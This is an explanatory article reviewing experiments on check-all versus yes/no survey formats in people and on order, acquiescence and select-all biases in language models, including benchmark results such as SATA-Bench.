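On the web, switching from the list to the yes/no format added 4 points. Then switching from web to telephone made almost no difference, so the telephone count is inflated only relative to the list. Most of the format gap came from the sports question. On the other three questions, the yes/no format added only 1.7 points on average.

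Differences in opposite directions could cancel out in an average, so Smyth and colleagues also looked at the 101 individual options in their yes/no comparisons. The number of options that were more popular by telephone equaled the number that were more popular on the web, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

The experiment didn't include a check-all list read over the telephone, because the researchers considered it impractical, so it can't show whether a list would do even worse when people have to remember it. But it does help interpret two older studies that changed the channel and the format together. In one, people answering yes/no questions by telephone said yes to more options than others chose from a show card, and the researchers attributed this to the channel. In the other, people reported more options in a yes/no questionnaire sent by mail than others chose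 from a show card. Format is the simpler explanation, because the yes/no group reported more options in both studies, although it talked to an interviewer only in the first.

### British adults in three channels

*Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with British adults and added face-to-face interviews. The study asked people which of eight measures would reduce poverty and which of eight things they liked about their neighborhood. It assigned people to channels at random but didn't use lists by telephone. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Is it a good idea to optimise question format* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2011), gives the unadjusted average number of options chosen.

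| Question and format | Face-to-face | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, list | 2.84 | – | 2.90 |
| Poverty, yes/no | 5.13 | 5.02 | 4.41 |
| Neighborhood, list | 4.09 | – | 3.94 |
| Neighborhood, yes/no | 5.74 | 6.01 | 5.60 |

Respondents chose nearly the same number of options from the lists face-to-face and on the web, even though web respondents were much faster. The poverty list took 19 seconds on the web and 52 face-to-face, and the neighborhood list took 15 and 38. Some of the extra time in interviews was probably spent talking and recording answers. If the web respondents were skimming more, it didn't make them choose fewer options.

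Unlike in the student survey, the yes/no counts varied by channel. After adjusting for differences in who responded, Nicolaas and colleagues found that people said yes to 0.8 more poverty measures face-to-face than on the web, and 0.5 more by telephone. On the neighborhood question, the telephone count was again 0.5 higher than the web count, but the face-to-face count did not differ significantly from the web count. There is no correct number of things to like about a neighborhood, so these counts can be called high only relative to the web. The format mattered much more than the channel. Even on the web, where the yes/no counts were lowest, people chose about 1.5 more options on each question than from a list.

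These results need caution because only 47% of the people assigned to the web responded, compared with 73% face-to-face and 69% by telephone. The adjustment covered sex, age, ethnicity, marital status and employment, but people willing to complete a web survey may differ in other ways. As a partial check, a second sample from the British Household Panel Survey also compared the channels. People in that sample reported liking an average of 0.9 more things about their neighborhood by telephone than on the web, but the difference on poverty was smaller and not significant. The higher telephone count for neighborhoods is therefore the best supported of these channel effects, although response rates in the second sample varied even more between channels.

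The type of question may explain why the students' answers varied less. Most of the student questions were about facts, such as what they owned, while both British questions asked for opinions. One student question did ask for an opinion, about which descriptions fitted their campus. With the options in one order, students chose a similar number by telephone and on the web, but with the order reversed, they chose significantly more by telephone.

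Smyth and colleagues also worded their questions more neutrally, asking whether a description "does or does not" apply, while the British interviewers asked questions like "Would increasing pensions reduce poverty?" The British wording could have encouraged people to agree, but Nicolaas and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding a token alternative to the question usually made little difference.

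The British data also give less support to the idea that people skim lists from the top. People who answered the lists quickly were no more likely than slower ones to choose only from the top half. Slower respondents still marked far fewer options than the yes/no group (3.7 versus 5.3 on poverty and 4.1 versus 5.8 on neighborhoods), whereas in the earlier student experiments slower list respondents marked about as many as the yes/no group.

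### Why people said yes

To find out why the yes/no answers differed between channels, the British researchers interviewed 37 of the respondents again. They had chosen many of the 37 for behavior that suggests satisficing, such as agreeing with two opposite statements. The respondents answered some questions with an interviewer in the room and others alone on a laptop, then explained how they had reached each answer. The analysis covered six of the eight poverty measures.

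Some respondents had hardly thought about the question. One web respondent, asked about a "yes" answer, said, "To tell you the truth, I just clicked it." Careless answers were more common on the web, and almost all of them were "yes".

Others had thought about the question and had mixed views. They would have liked an answer such as "possibly" or "it depends", and most said yes when they had to choose. This was more common face-to-face. A few people also worried about how a "no" would look. One woman, asked face-to-face about raising income support, a British welfare benefit, wondered, "what's somebody going to think me saying no".

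The web count was lower, although careless yeses should have made it higher. If the interviews are a good guide, the more thoughtful yeses and the polite ones outweighed the careless ones. But the interviews can't show how common each reason was, because the researchers deliberately chose unusual respondents. The survey answers also give only mixed support to the idea that people worried about how they would look. The number of yeses to increasing income support differed significantly between channels, but the number to redistributing wealth, which should be at least as sensitive, did not.

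The interviews show that "yes" can be the easy answer. Separate yes/no questions make people respond to every option, but people may still answer without thinking about each one.

Saying yes to everything could explain some of the high telephone count for neighborhoods, but probably not all of it. By telephone, 23.2% of people said yes to all eight items, compared with 15.7% on the web. If the extra 7.5 percentage points are people who would otherwise have said yes to about five items, like most other respondents, their additional yeses would raise the average by about 0.2, which is less than half of the 0.5 difference between telephone and web.

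### Answering in a channel people didn't want

If satisficing depends on motivation, people who have to use a channel they dislike should take more shortcuts. Smyth, Olson and Kasabian (2014), in *The Effect of Answering in a Preferred Versus a Non-Preferred Survey Mode*, tested this in Nebraska. They asked people by telephone how they preferred to take surveys, and a year later sent them a survey by mail or on the web. One question asked which of seven financial cutbacks they had made, such as eating out less or putting off buying a car. Half of the respondents got the question as a list and half got it in yes/no form.

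| | List | Yes/no | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in a channel they had not preferred | 1.33 | 1.81 | 422 |
| Answered in their preferred channel | 1.74 | 1.28 | 135 |

People answering through a channel they did not prefer reported, on average, about half a cutback more in the yes/no format than in the list format. People answering through their preferred channel reported more cutbacks in the list format, but the difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that people in a non-preferred channel had satisficed when the list format gave them the chance.

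This is less convincing than it looks. If people in a non-preferred channel were skimming the list, the two groups should differ mainly on the list, since everyone given the yes/no questions has to answer about each cutback. Instead, the groups differed by 0.41 on the list and by 0.54 on the yes/no questions, and skimming can't easily explain the larger difference.

The researchers also didn't randomly decide who answered in their preferred channel. They assigned people to mail or web at random, but people then chose whether to respond. More than half of the respondents had said they preferred an interviewer, which the follow-up didn't offer, so they could only be in the non-preferred group. The difference between the groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but the results were weaker when the researchers compared people by the channel they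 had first been assigned. The experiment is some evidence that motivation affects how people use lists, but it needs repeating with more people in their preferred channel.

### Hidden options and small screens

Screen design can change answers within a single channel by making some options harder to see. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* describes a 2004 experiment by the survey researcher Mick Couper and colleagues. One group saw every option beside a radio button (a round button that allows one choice). A second group had to open a drop-down menu, and a third saw only five options at a time in a scrolling window. The third group tended to choose one of the first five options.

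Couper and colleagues doubted that satisficing was the cause, because people chose "none of the above" about equally often in all three layouts, even though its place at the bottom of the list made it easiest to reach with radio buttons. But this test would miss many people who were satisficing, because someone who stops at the first acceptable option doesn't need "none of the above".

They suggested that people think more about the early options, and that later ones then have to beat a favorite. Select-all items could help separate this explanation for primacy, the tendency to choose early options, from the possibility that people stop reading partway down the list. If competition between options causes primacy, it should be weaker when people can mark several, whereas people who stop reading should still favor the top.

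*Eye-Tracking Data* (Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2010) gives more direct evidence that respondents were reluctant to pay attention to options that were hidden at first, or to read definitions that were only a click away. People can't mark options they never see, so hiding part of a select-all list should lower the number of options they choose. Couper's experiment couldn't test this because its questions allowed only one answer.

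Wenz's *Completing Web Surveys on Mobile Devices* found no significant difference in the number of options ticked in check-all questions between people with screens under four inches and people with larger screens. The data came from a British survey that was not designed for phones. People with the small screens were more likely to drop out, wrote shorter answers and more often gave the same rating to every item in a grid. This is weak evidence that screen size doesn't affect the number of options chosen, since the people most annoyed by a small screen may have left before finishing.

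### Designs that raise the count

In 2017, the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, asked people to mark the immigration policies they supported on a list. By 2019, it required them to say whether they supported or opposed each one. Support for more border patrols rose from 46% to 67%, and support for giving legal status to undocumented immigrants rose from 54% to 64%, according to an article on the political science site Good Authority.

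These figures are higher than those from the old format, but the comparison isn't an experiment. Different people answered in different years, and some opinions may have changed in between. The change in format probably explains much of the rise, because both policies gained support at once and randomized experiments have found gaps in the same direction. But the 21-point rise for border patrols is much larger than the 8-point average gap in Pew Research Center's randomized experiment, so it isn't a good estimate of the format effect alone.

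The list may have missed real supporters, which would make the newer figures closer to people's real opinions, as the article argues, but random answers or a tendency to agree could also explain the increase. Support rose for both a conservative and a liberal policy, and by nearly the same amount among Democrats and Republicans. The article says this would not happen if people were answering at random, but it could. Suppose 54% of people left the border-patrol box empty because they hadn't thought about the policy. If they then had to choose and did so at random, about half would pick "support", which would raise the figure from 46% to 73%. The same would happen with the other policy and in both parties. A tendency to agree would also raise support for both policies.

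Another kind of inflation occurs when people give more answers than the question asks for. Pete Cape, of the survey company SSI, describes a test that asked people for their one main motivation for taking part in sports or exercise, but used check boxes, which allowed several answers. Only 57% of people gave a single answer, and about four in ten gave more than one. The average was 1.7 answers, so those who gave several must have averaged about 2.6.

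A second group also got the instruction "Please select only one reason," and 63% of them gave a single answer, 6 points more than in the first group. With 262 and 245 people in the two groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in single answers to an increase of 14 or 15 percentage points.

These counts are too high for a question that asked for one answer, but they may be accurate, because people can exercise for their health, for company and for fun. Check boxes may have let them report real motives that radio buttons would have excluded. The test had no radio-button group, so it can't show whether the boxes encouraged people to think of more motives or only allowed them to report those they already had in mind.

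Some of these people may have ticked several motives to avoid comparing them and choosing the main one. That would be satisficing, even though each extra answer took another click. Others may have missed the word "main", or felt that no single motive was the most important.

Cape's solution is to ask for all of a person's motives first and then, if there are several, ask which is the main one. Programming the survey to accept only one answer would also prevent extra ticks, but researchers couldn't then tell who had a single motive and who had to leave others out.

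## Tests of survey response biases in language models

If language models satisfice, they should show the behaviors that satisficing produces in people, such as favoring one end of a list or agreeing with whatever a question suggests. Researchers have tested for these behaviors by giving models two versions of the same survey question and comparing the answers. Most of these tests use opinion questions that allow only one answer.

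### Paired questions and harmless changes

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). They took questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and wrote a second version of each, changing one feature known to affect people's answers.

| Change to the question | What people tend to do | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
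| Ask whether the respondent agrees with one side | Agree more often (acquiescence) | 176 |
| Ask about forbidding something instead of not allowing it | Answer differently, although the two mean the same | 40 |
| Reverse the order of the options | Favor the top of a written list (primacy) | 271 |
| Add "don't know" to a scale that has a middle option | Spread over both, if they have no opinion | 126 |
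| Remove the middle option | Move to the mild answers on either side | 126 |

The control questions contained typing errors, which earlier research suggests people can read without changing their answers. One kind of error changed an occasional letter, another swapped two letters in each longer word, and a third scrambled every letter of a word except the first and last. In total, 739 question pairs tested a bias and 1,839 tested typing errors.

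The researchers asked nine models each version of a question 50 times. The models are now several generations old: six Llama 2 models, a model based on Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of GPT-3.5. For each pair of versions, the researchers measured the change in how often a model chose the options that the bias should affect. They then tested whether the average change across all pairs differed from zero.

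No model followed the human pattern on all five biases, and every model's answers changed significantly in response to at least some typing errors. The largest Llama 2 model without chat training came closest to that pattern, but typing errors shifted its answers for three of the five biases.

Adding typos to a question helps show why a model's answer changed. A model that picks option A more often when the question begins "Wouldn't you agree" appears to be showing acquiescence. If it also picks A more often when the original question only has typos added, it may be reacting to any unusual wording. Random instability can't easily explain such a shift toward A, because changes in opposite directions would mostly cancel out in the average.

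The control is imperfect because Tjuatja and colleagues didn't give the same pairs to people. People might also react to scrambled words, since scrambling most of a word's letters makes a question harder to read, and Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing when a task gets harder. An occasional wrong letter is a safer control.

Training chat models on human ratings of their answers didn't make them more like people in this test. The chat versions of Llama 2 were generally less affected than the plain versions by the changes that affect people, but more affected by typing errors. Typing errors significantly affected both versions in 29 comparisons, and the chat version's answers changed more in 23 of them. People tend to be less affected by wording when they are sure of their opinion, but seven of the nine models showed no such link.

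The study's results on option order need checking against its code. The printed formula takes how often a model chose an option when it came last and subtracts how often it chose the same option when it came first. A positive result therefore means the model favored later options (recency), but the study counts positive results as human-like while describing humans as favoring earlier ones (primacy). Unless the code uses the opposite sign, the study's conclusions about whether models show the human order effect are backwards.

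### Letters and order

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) studied how much of a model's answer comes from the option letters and their order. Using first-token scoring, they gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income.

To separate the letters from the answers, they put the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. For a question with $k$ options, they defined a preference for the letter A as:

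$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the letter A across the orders. Each answer gets the letter A equally often, so a model that responds only to the content has an A-bias of zero. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was particularly strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

Averaging over the orders also shows how much the content of the answers matters. Suppose a model gives the option labeled A a probability of 0.8 whatever it stands for. On a question about sex, it gives "male" 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, averaging 0.5. A model that prefers the answer "male" would give it 0.8 in both orders, averaging 0.8.

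For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the averages were close to uniform on every question, so the content of the options had hardly affected their answers. Models with instruction training varied more from question to question, but their answers were still generally more evenly spread across the options than those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were still closer to a uniform split than to the population's on 19 of the 25 questions.

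A model has no sex or health insurance to report, so an even split between answers isn't always a mistake. But one question asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, and a model predicting how Americans answer should have given "no" a much higher probability than "yes".

In studies that compare models' opinions with those of different groups, a model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the American Community Survey and in several opinion surveys, so a close match with a group doesn't necessarily mean that the model shares its views.

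### Which end of the list?

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, used written answers instead of first-token probabilities. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and made 11 altered versions of each. Some versions changed the answer options, for example by reversing their order, and others changed the wording, for example by adding typos or paraphrasing the question. They asked nine models each version, including the original, 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews.

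They expected primacy but found recency in all nine models. The table shows how much more often each model chose the originally first option once it moved to the end, and the share of questions on which the 25 answers had exactly the same distribution after a change.

| Model | Increase when the first option moved to the end | Same answers after reversal | Same answers after random typos |
|---|---|---|---|
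| Llama-3.3-70B | 118% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,027% | 8% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 69% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 53% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 32% | 48% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 189% | 47% | 50% |

The 2,027% increase looks so large partly because it started from a low rate. Each model answered 1,550 questions in each version, so a 21-fold increase is possible only if Llama-3.1-8B originally chose the first option less than 5% of the time. The median increase was 82%. As a rough comparison, people given Pew's list of personal traits marked the first one about 36% more often than the last. This is the opposite direction from the models' effect, although Pew's question allowed several answers.

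The models' recency bias is a problem for the comparison with people. If reading from the top and stopping early explained their answers, the models should have shown primacy. Rupprecht and colleagues liken the bias to the recency people show when an interviewer reads the options aloud. But that comparison is limited because listeners can forget the early options, whereas a model has the whole written list in its prompt when it answers.

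Reversing the options also changed their numbers, so "Very important" could go from answer 1 to answer 5. A model that prefers high numbers, or assumes that a higher number means more, would give the same result as one that prefers the last option. Separating these explanations requires changing the order and the numbers independently.

The last two columns of the table also show why a control matters. In most of the models, random typos changed the answers about as often as reversing the options did, and only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were clearly more sensitive to the reversal. But requiring identical answers is a very strict test, because a model that answers partly at random would often fail it even if it got the same question twice. This probably explains much of the instability in the smallest models. The direction of the order effect is better evidence, because random variation wouldn't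 favor the last option in all nine models.

Later work also finds strong order effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes these effects as generally modest in people. But in its tests of respondents simulated with a small model, Phi-3-mini, reversing the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost a full point on a five-point scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found order effects in every model it tested on 134 four-option questions. Letting models reason before answering open-ended questions generally made less difference than changing the format.

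Order effects are therefore common in models and often larger than in people, but they don't consistently favor the end that satisficing predicts.

### Yes or no?

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested models for acquiescence using 7,595 items in English, German and Polish, each in five wordings. The items came from legal texts and, unlike opinion questions, had correct answers. For example, a model might have to decide whether a contract clause limits someone's liability.

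The neutral wording asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "Cap" and "Uncapped". The other wordings asked whether the first label applied, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it did. If models acquiesce, they should choose the first label more often when that means saying yes. The table shows how often each model's answers in English amounted to choosing the first label. It omits an ambiguous "Don't you agree" wording.

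| Model | Neutral choice | "Yes" to a plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "No" to "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Every model chose the first label less often with the plain yes/no question than with the neutral wording, by 15 to 41 percentage points. Acquiescence in people works in the other direction, and Braun cites an estimate of around 10% for it. The pattern was consistent across models only in English. With the plain question, two of the five models leaned towards yes in German, and one did in Polish.

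Braun concludes that, in English, models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. The last column doesn't support this. If someone asks whether you disagree that a clause limits liability, "no" means you think it does. A bias towards "no" should therefore make the values in the last column higher than those in the neutral column, but they are lower for all five models. Braun finds an increase in "no" for most models because he compares these answers with how often models choose the second label when the question is neutral, and that label has the opposite meaning.

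A simpler description is that models chose the first label most often with the neutral wording. In some cases, that wording may have caused the error. On the liability task, Llama-3.1-8B chose "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses with the neutral wording, although only half had a cap. With the plain yes/no question, it answered yes for 456, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. Much of the movement towards "no" on this task therefore corrected errors.

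Question wording may also explain why Tjuatja and colleagues found no clear pattern of acquiescence. Many of their questions began with phrases like "wouldn't you agree", and Braun points out that a "yes" to such a question can be ambiguous.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias towards yes in some models and towards no in others, including current reasoning models. People also differ in how much they acquiesce, but their average error is usually towards yes, while models share no common direction.

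### What a yes/no bias consists of

A model's bias toward "no" might come from the word itself, from its position at the end of the prompt, or from a tendency to reject what the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these possibilities in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various reasoning settings on 20 moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials.

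Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others whether it opposed it. A model with a consistent view should support the action equally often in both. Huang's basic measure is the difference:

$$d = P(\text{supports action} \mid \text{“approve?”}) - P(\text{supports action} \mid \text{“oppose?”})$$

It is 0 for a consistent model, 1 for a model that always says yes, and −1 for one that always says no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", so it nearly always said no. Huang then switched the order of the two words and split the score into two parts:

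$$\underbrace{-0.91}_{\text{yes listed first}} = \underbrace{-0.70}_{\text{word}} + \underbrace{(-0.21)}_{\text{position}}$$

The position part changes sign when the words switch places, so the score was about −0.49 when "no" was listed first. The model's answers were biased mainly toward the word "no", and less strongly toward whichever word came last.

Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, which revealed a bias that the yes/no test had not shown. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored −0.08 on the yes/no version, but with neutral labels it favored the answer that affirmed the question, by 0.42 on the same kind of scale. It tended to approve when the question was about approving and to oppose when it was about opposing. This bias is closer to human acquiescence than a preference for the word "yes" would be, because it depends on the answer's meaning.

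Reasoning reduced some of these biases. Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Claude Opus 5 had several biases with reasoning off but almost none at its highest reasoning setting. However, a model may not reason even when asked to. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls.

Models in Huang's test were most affected by the wording on dilemmas where they had no strong preference. People also tend to be more affected by wording when they are unsure, but the cause may not be the same. If a model is almost certain to support an action, a small influence in either direction can't change its answers much.

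### Other signs of satisficing

Frequent "don't know" answers from people can be a sign of strong satisficing. In the interviews by Rupprecht and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B never chose "don't know" on the original questions, while Qwen2.5-7B did so about 29% of the time. On questions about elections, Qwen failed to give a usable opinion in 91% of interviews. That looks more like a result of training to avoid sensitive topics than like satisficing.

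One prompt change resembles an attempt to raise a respondent's motivation. It added text saying that the question was very important to the research and that the model had better not refuse. The share of "don't know" and invalid answers fell from 12% to 7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro but rose from 7% to 11% for Yi-1.5-6B. Even Gemini's decrease is weak evidence of a motivation effect, because the text also directly told the model not to refuse.

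Removing the "don't know" option moved some smaller models' answers slightly towards the middle of the scale and left those of most larger models nearly unchanged. Adding a middle option had a clearer effect. It consistently moved the answers of Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini and Mistral towards the middle, as it often does with people, but had no consistent effect on the smaller models.

Another sign of satisficing is giving many items the same rating. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to complete the same 68-item questionnaire. Answers within a questionnaire varied less for the models (average standard deviation 0.79) than for the employees (1.19), but the models may have been portraying a moderate, typical employee instead of rating carelessly. Telling the models to avoid the bias didn't close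 the gap.

### Simulated people and select-all questions

Little of this research uses questions that allow several answers. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked models to answer select-all questions as particular people. Each prompt described someone by four characteristics, such as age and education, and each model played up to 500 people per question. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated survey panels, although the main results count against the usual way of validating them.

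For each question, the models selected the options that applied and, in response to a separate prompt, gave the probability of each option from 0 to 100%. The sum of these probabilities is the number of options the simulated person should choose on average. The table shows the results for two questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The human figures come from real check-all answers.

| Question and model | People | Model's selections | Sum of model's probabilities |
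|---|---|---|---|
| Media use, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.96 | 2.55 | 2.31 |
| Media use, GPT-4o mini | 1.96 | 2.16 | 1.99 |
| Media use, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.96 | 2.33 | 2.05 |
| Life events, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Life events, GPT-4o mini | 1.39 | 2.06 | 1.63 |
| Life events, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.39 | 1.85 | 1.79 |
| Life events, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| Life events, GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.47 |

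The models selected more options than people did in six of the eight comparisons. The two exceptions, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, answered only the question about life events, so they provide little evidence of a trend among newer models. On a German question that allowed up to two answers, each of the three models tested chose an average of 2.00 answers, compared with 1.91 for people.

The models' counts are high compared with people's check-all answers, which may be too low. If the true human counts were 1.42 times as high, the ratio Callegaro and colleagues found for yes/no questions, only one of the eight model counts would still be too high, and only slightly.

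Asking about each option didn't reliably raise the count for models as it does for people. The sum of the probabilities was higher than the number of selections in three comparisons and lower in five. This isn't a direct test of the human format effect, because a probability of 40% is neither a yes nor a no, and the models gave all the probabilities in one reply.

The models also selected too few different options. Across these two questions and the German one, 66 of the 128 options were never chosen by any simulated person, counting each option once for every model that saw it. For example, 22.1% of real respondents had visited an emergency room, but none of the people simulated by two of the five models had. Doudkin's instruction to give answers that were "typical and plausible" for the person could have caused this, but removing it on one question did not change the number of unchosen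 options.

Skimming should lower the number of options marked, but most of these models missed many options altogether and still marked too many overall because they chose the common ones too often. Comparing only the average counts would not show this difference.

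## How many options language models select when several are correct

In Doudkin's study, most of the models that played survey respondents chose more options than real people did, but there was no answer key to show whose count was wrong. The most detailed results for questions with several correct options come from SATA-Bench, Xu and colleagues' collection of 1,604 select-all test questions with an answer key. On those questions, nearly every model selected too few options on average.

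### How the questions were made

Xu and colleagues adapted their questions from six existing datasets. One contains reading-comprehension questions with several right answers. The other five are for labeling tasks, such as choosing the topics of a news report, the kinds of toxic language in web text, or the subject headings of a biomedical article.

Each select-all question comes from a labeled text and lists that text's correct labels alongside wrong ones, which were generally drawn at random from the dataset's other labels. The target was two to three times as many options as correct answers. Every question has at least two correct options, and the average is 3.55. The larger models are told in their instructions that more than one option is correct, which should discourage single answers.

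Xu and colleagues then removed questions that were vague, hard to read or nearly identical to others. Five people judged whether each remaining question was clear. At least two annotators then checked each answer, and a third decided when they disagreed.

Randomly chosen wrong options are often easy to reject. The question about a wheat tender, for instance, lists "money-supply" and "sugar" as possible topics. Models are less likely to over-select from such options than from plausible wrong answers, so the results may apply less well to exams with deliberately tempting wrong options.

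The answer key may also be biased towards the models' answers. The annotators could see the dataset's original answer and the anonymous answers of four models, including versions of Claude, Grok and Gemini. Their guidelines told them to try each question on their own first, but visible answers are hard to ignore.

### Most models selected too few

Xu and colleagues tested 27 models, all released by April 2025. Twenty reasoned in writing and then listed their chosen letters. For the other seven, which were small, the researchers used first-token scoring with a probability threshold. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a group of non-experts.

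| Model or group | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
| Grok 3 Think | 39.7% | 83.9% | 86.3% | +0.06 |
| Claude 3.7 Think | 37.9% | 85.0% | 78.8% | −0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 | 37.8% | 85.4% | 77.2% | −0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 |
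| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (first token) | 6.3% | 87.8% | 38.8% | −2.24 |

o3 had the highest exact match rate, at 41.8%. On average, 25 of the 27 models selected fewer options than were correct, and the two exceptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 Think, selected only slightly too many. The options that models chose were usually correct, but the models left out other correct ones. The shortfall grew as the number of correct options rose.

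The small models had the largest shortfalls, from 0.87 to 2.37 options per question. The scoring method probably explains part of this, because the letters' probabilities must sum to 1.

Xu and colleagues suspect that models select too few options because developers mostly train and test them on questions with one right answer. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain the larger models' results. GPT-4.1 selected about 3.5 options per question and o3 about 3.2, so neither was answering as if each question had only one right answer.

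Extra reasoning made little difference in the only fairly direct comparison available. Claude 3.7 selected about 0.1 more options per question with thinking mode on than with it off, and its exact-match score was practically the same.

### Errors in both directions

GPT-4.1's average count difference was only −0.04, but its average absolute difference was 0.85. If $d$ is the count difference on one question and a bar marks an average over all questions, the two figures give the average excess and the average shortfall:

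$$\text{excess} = \frac{\overline{|d|} + \overline{d}}{2}, \qquad \text{shortfall} = \frac{\overline{|d|} - \overline{d}}{2}$$

GPT-4.1 selected too many options on some questions and too few on others. The excess was 0.41 options per question and the shortfall was 0.45, so the errors almost canceled out. o3 under-selected overall, with a shortfall of 0.67, but still had an excess of 0.28.

The same calculation works for the six sources. The last three columns of this table are averages over models.

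| Source | Questions | Options | Correct options | Count difference | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 328 | 3–15 | 2.8 | −0.68 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Toxic language | 255 | 8 | 2.6 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| News topics | 248 | 6 | 2.4 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Biomedical headings | 260 | 15 | 5.7 | −1.71 | 0.26 | 1.97 |
| European Union laws | 311 | 15 | 5.3 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
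| Biotechnology events | 202 | 6 | 2.6 | −0.28 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Over-selection is therefore common on individual questions about toxic language, although the average for that source is close to zero. This may be due to the answer key as much as to the models. The original toxicity labels come from a program's scores and a cut-off that the researchers chose, so a model can easily judge borderline texts differently, in either direction.

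Under-selection is worst on biomedical articles and laws, which have the longest lists and the most correct options. This fits the survey explanation, since a reader who skims would miss the most options there. But the biomedical answer key consists of very broad subject headings, such as "Organisms" and "Phenomena and Processes", based on the work of expert indexers. A model that hasn't learned when indexers use such a heading could evaluate every option fully and still leave it out.

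### People on the same questions

Xu and colleagues also gave the questions to non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers could look things up but couldn't use AI systems, and had to spend at least two minutes on each question. The researchers collected nine answers per question, discarded 7.1% of all answers as careless, and randomly picked one of the remaining answers for each question.

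These people selected 0.6 too few options on average, the same kind of error that most of the models made. They also made many more wrong choices than the larger models, with a precision of 60.6%, so their low count doesn't mean that they ticked only the options they were sure of and got those right.

People selected the right number of options on 34.1% of questions, and 15 of the 20 larger models did so more often. The researchers write that people had a better sense than models did of how many options were correct, but these results don't support that for the larger models.

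The researchers' check for carelessness may have slightly lowered the human count of selected options. They added decoy options to each list and discarded every answer that included one, which would have removed some people who ticked too many options. The effect is probably small, since they discarded few answers for any reason.

These results can't show that people and models under-select for the same reason. The workers may have skimmed, or they may not have recognized some correct labels in specialist texts. They also didn't answer the questions in yes/no form, so we don't know whether that format would have raised their count, as it does in surveys.

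### Models that select too many

Exam questions on traditional Chinese medicine provide clearer cases of over-selection. In *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) tested 29 small open models (at most 14.8 billion parameters) on questions from Chinese licensing exams. Of the 38,279 questions, 2,386 had more than one correct option. Each of these had five options, with an average of 3.50 correct.

| Model | Options selected | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
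|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.84 | 85.3% | 93.2% | 44.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.82 | 76.3% | 83.4% | 18.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.61 | 74.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.40 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.25 | 92.5% | 86.9% | 50.3% |
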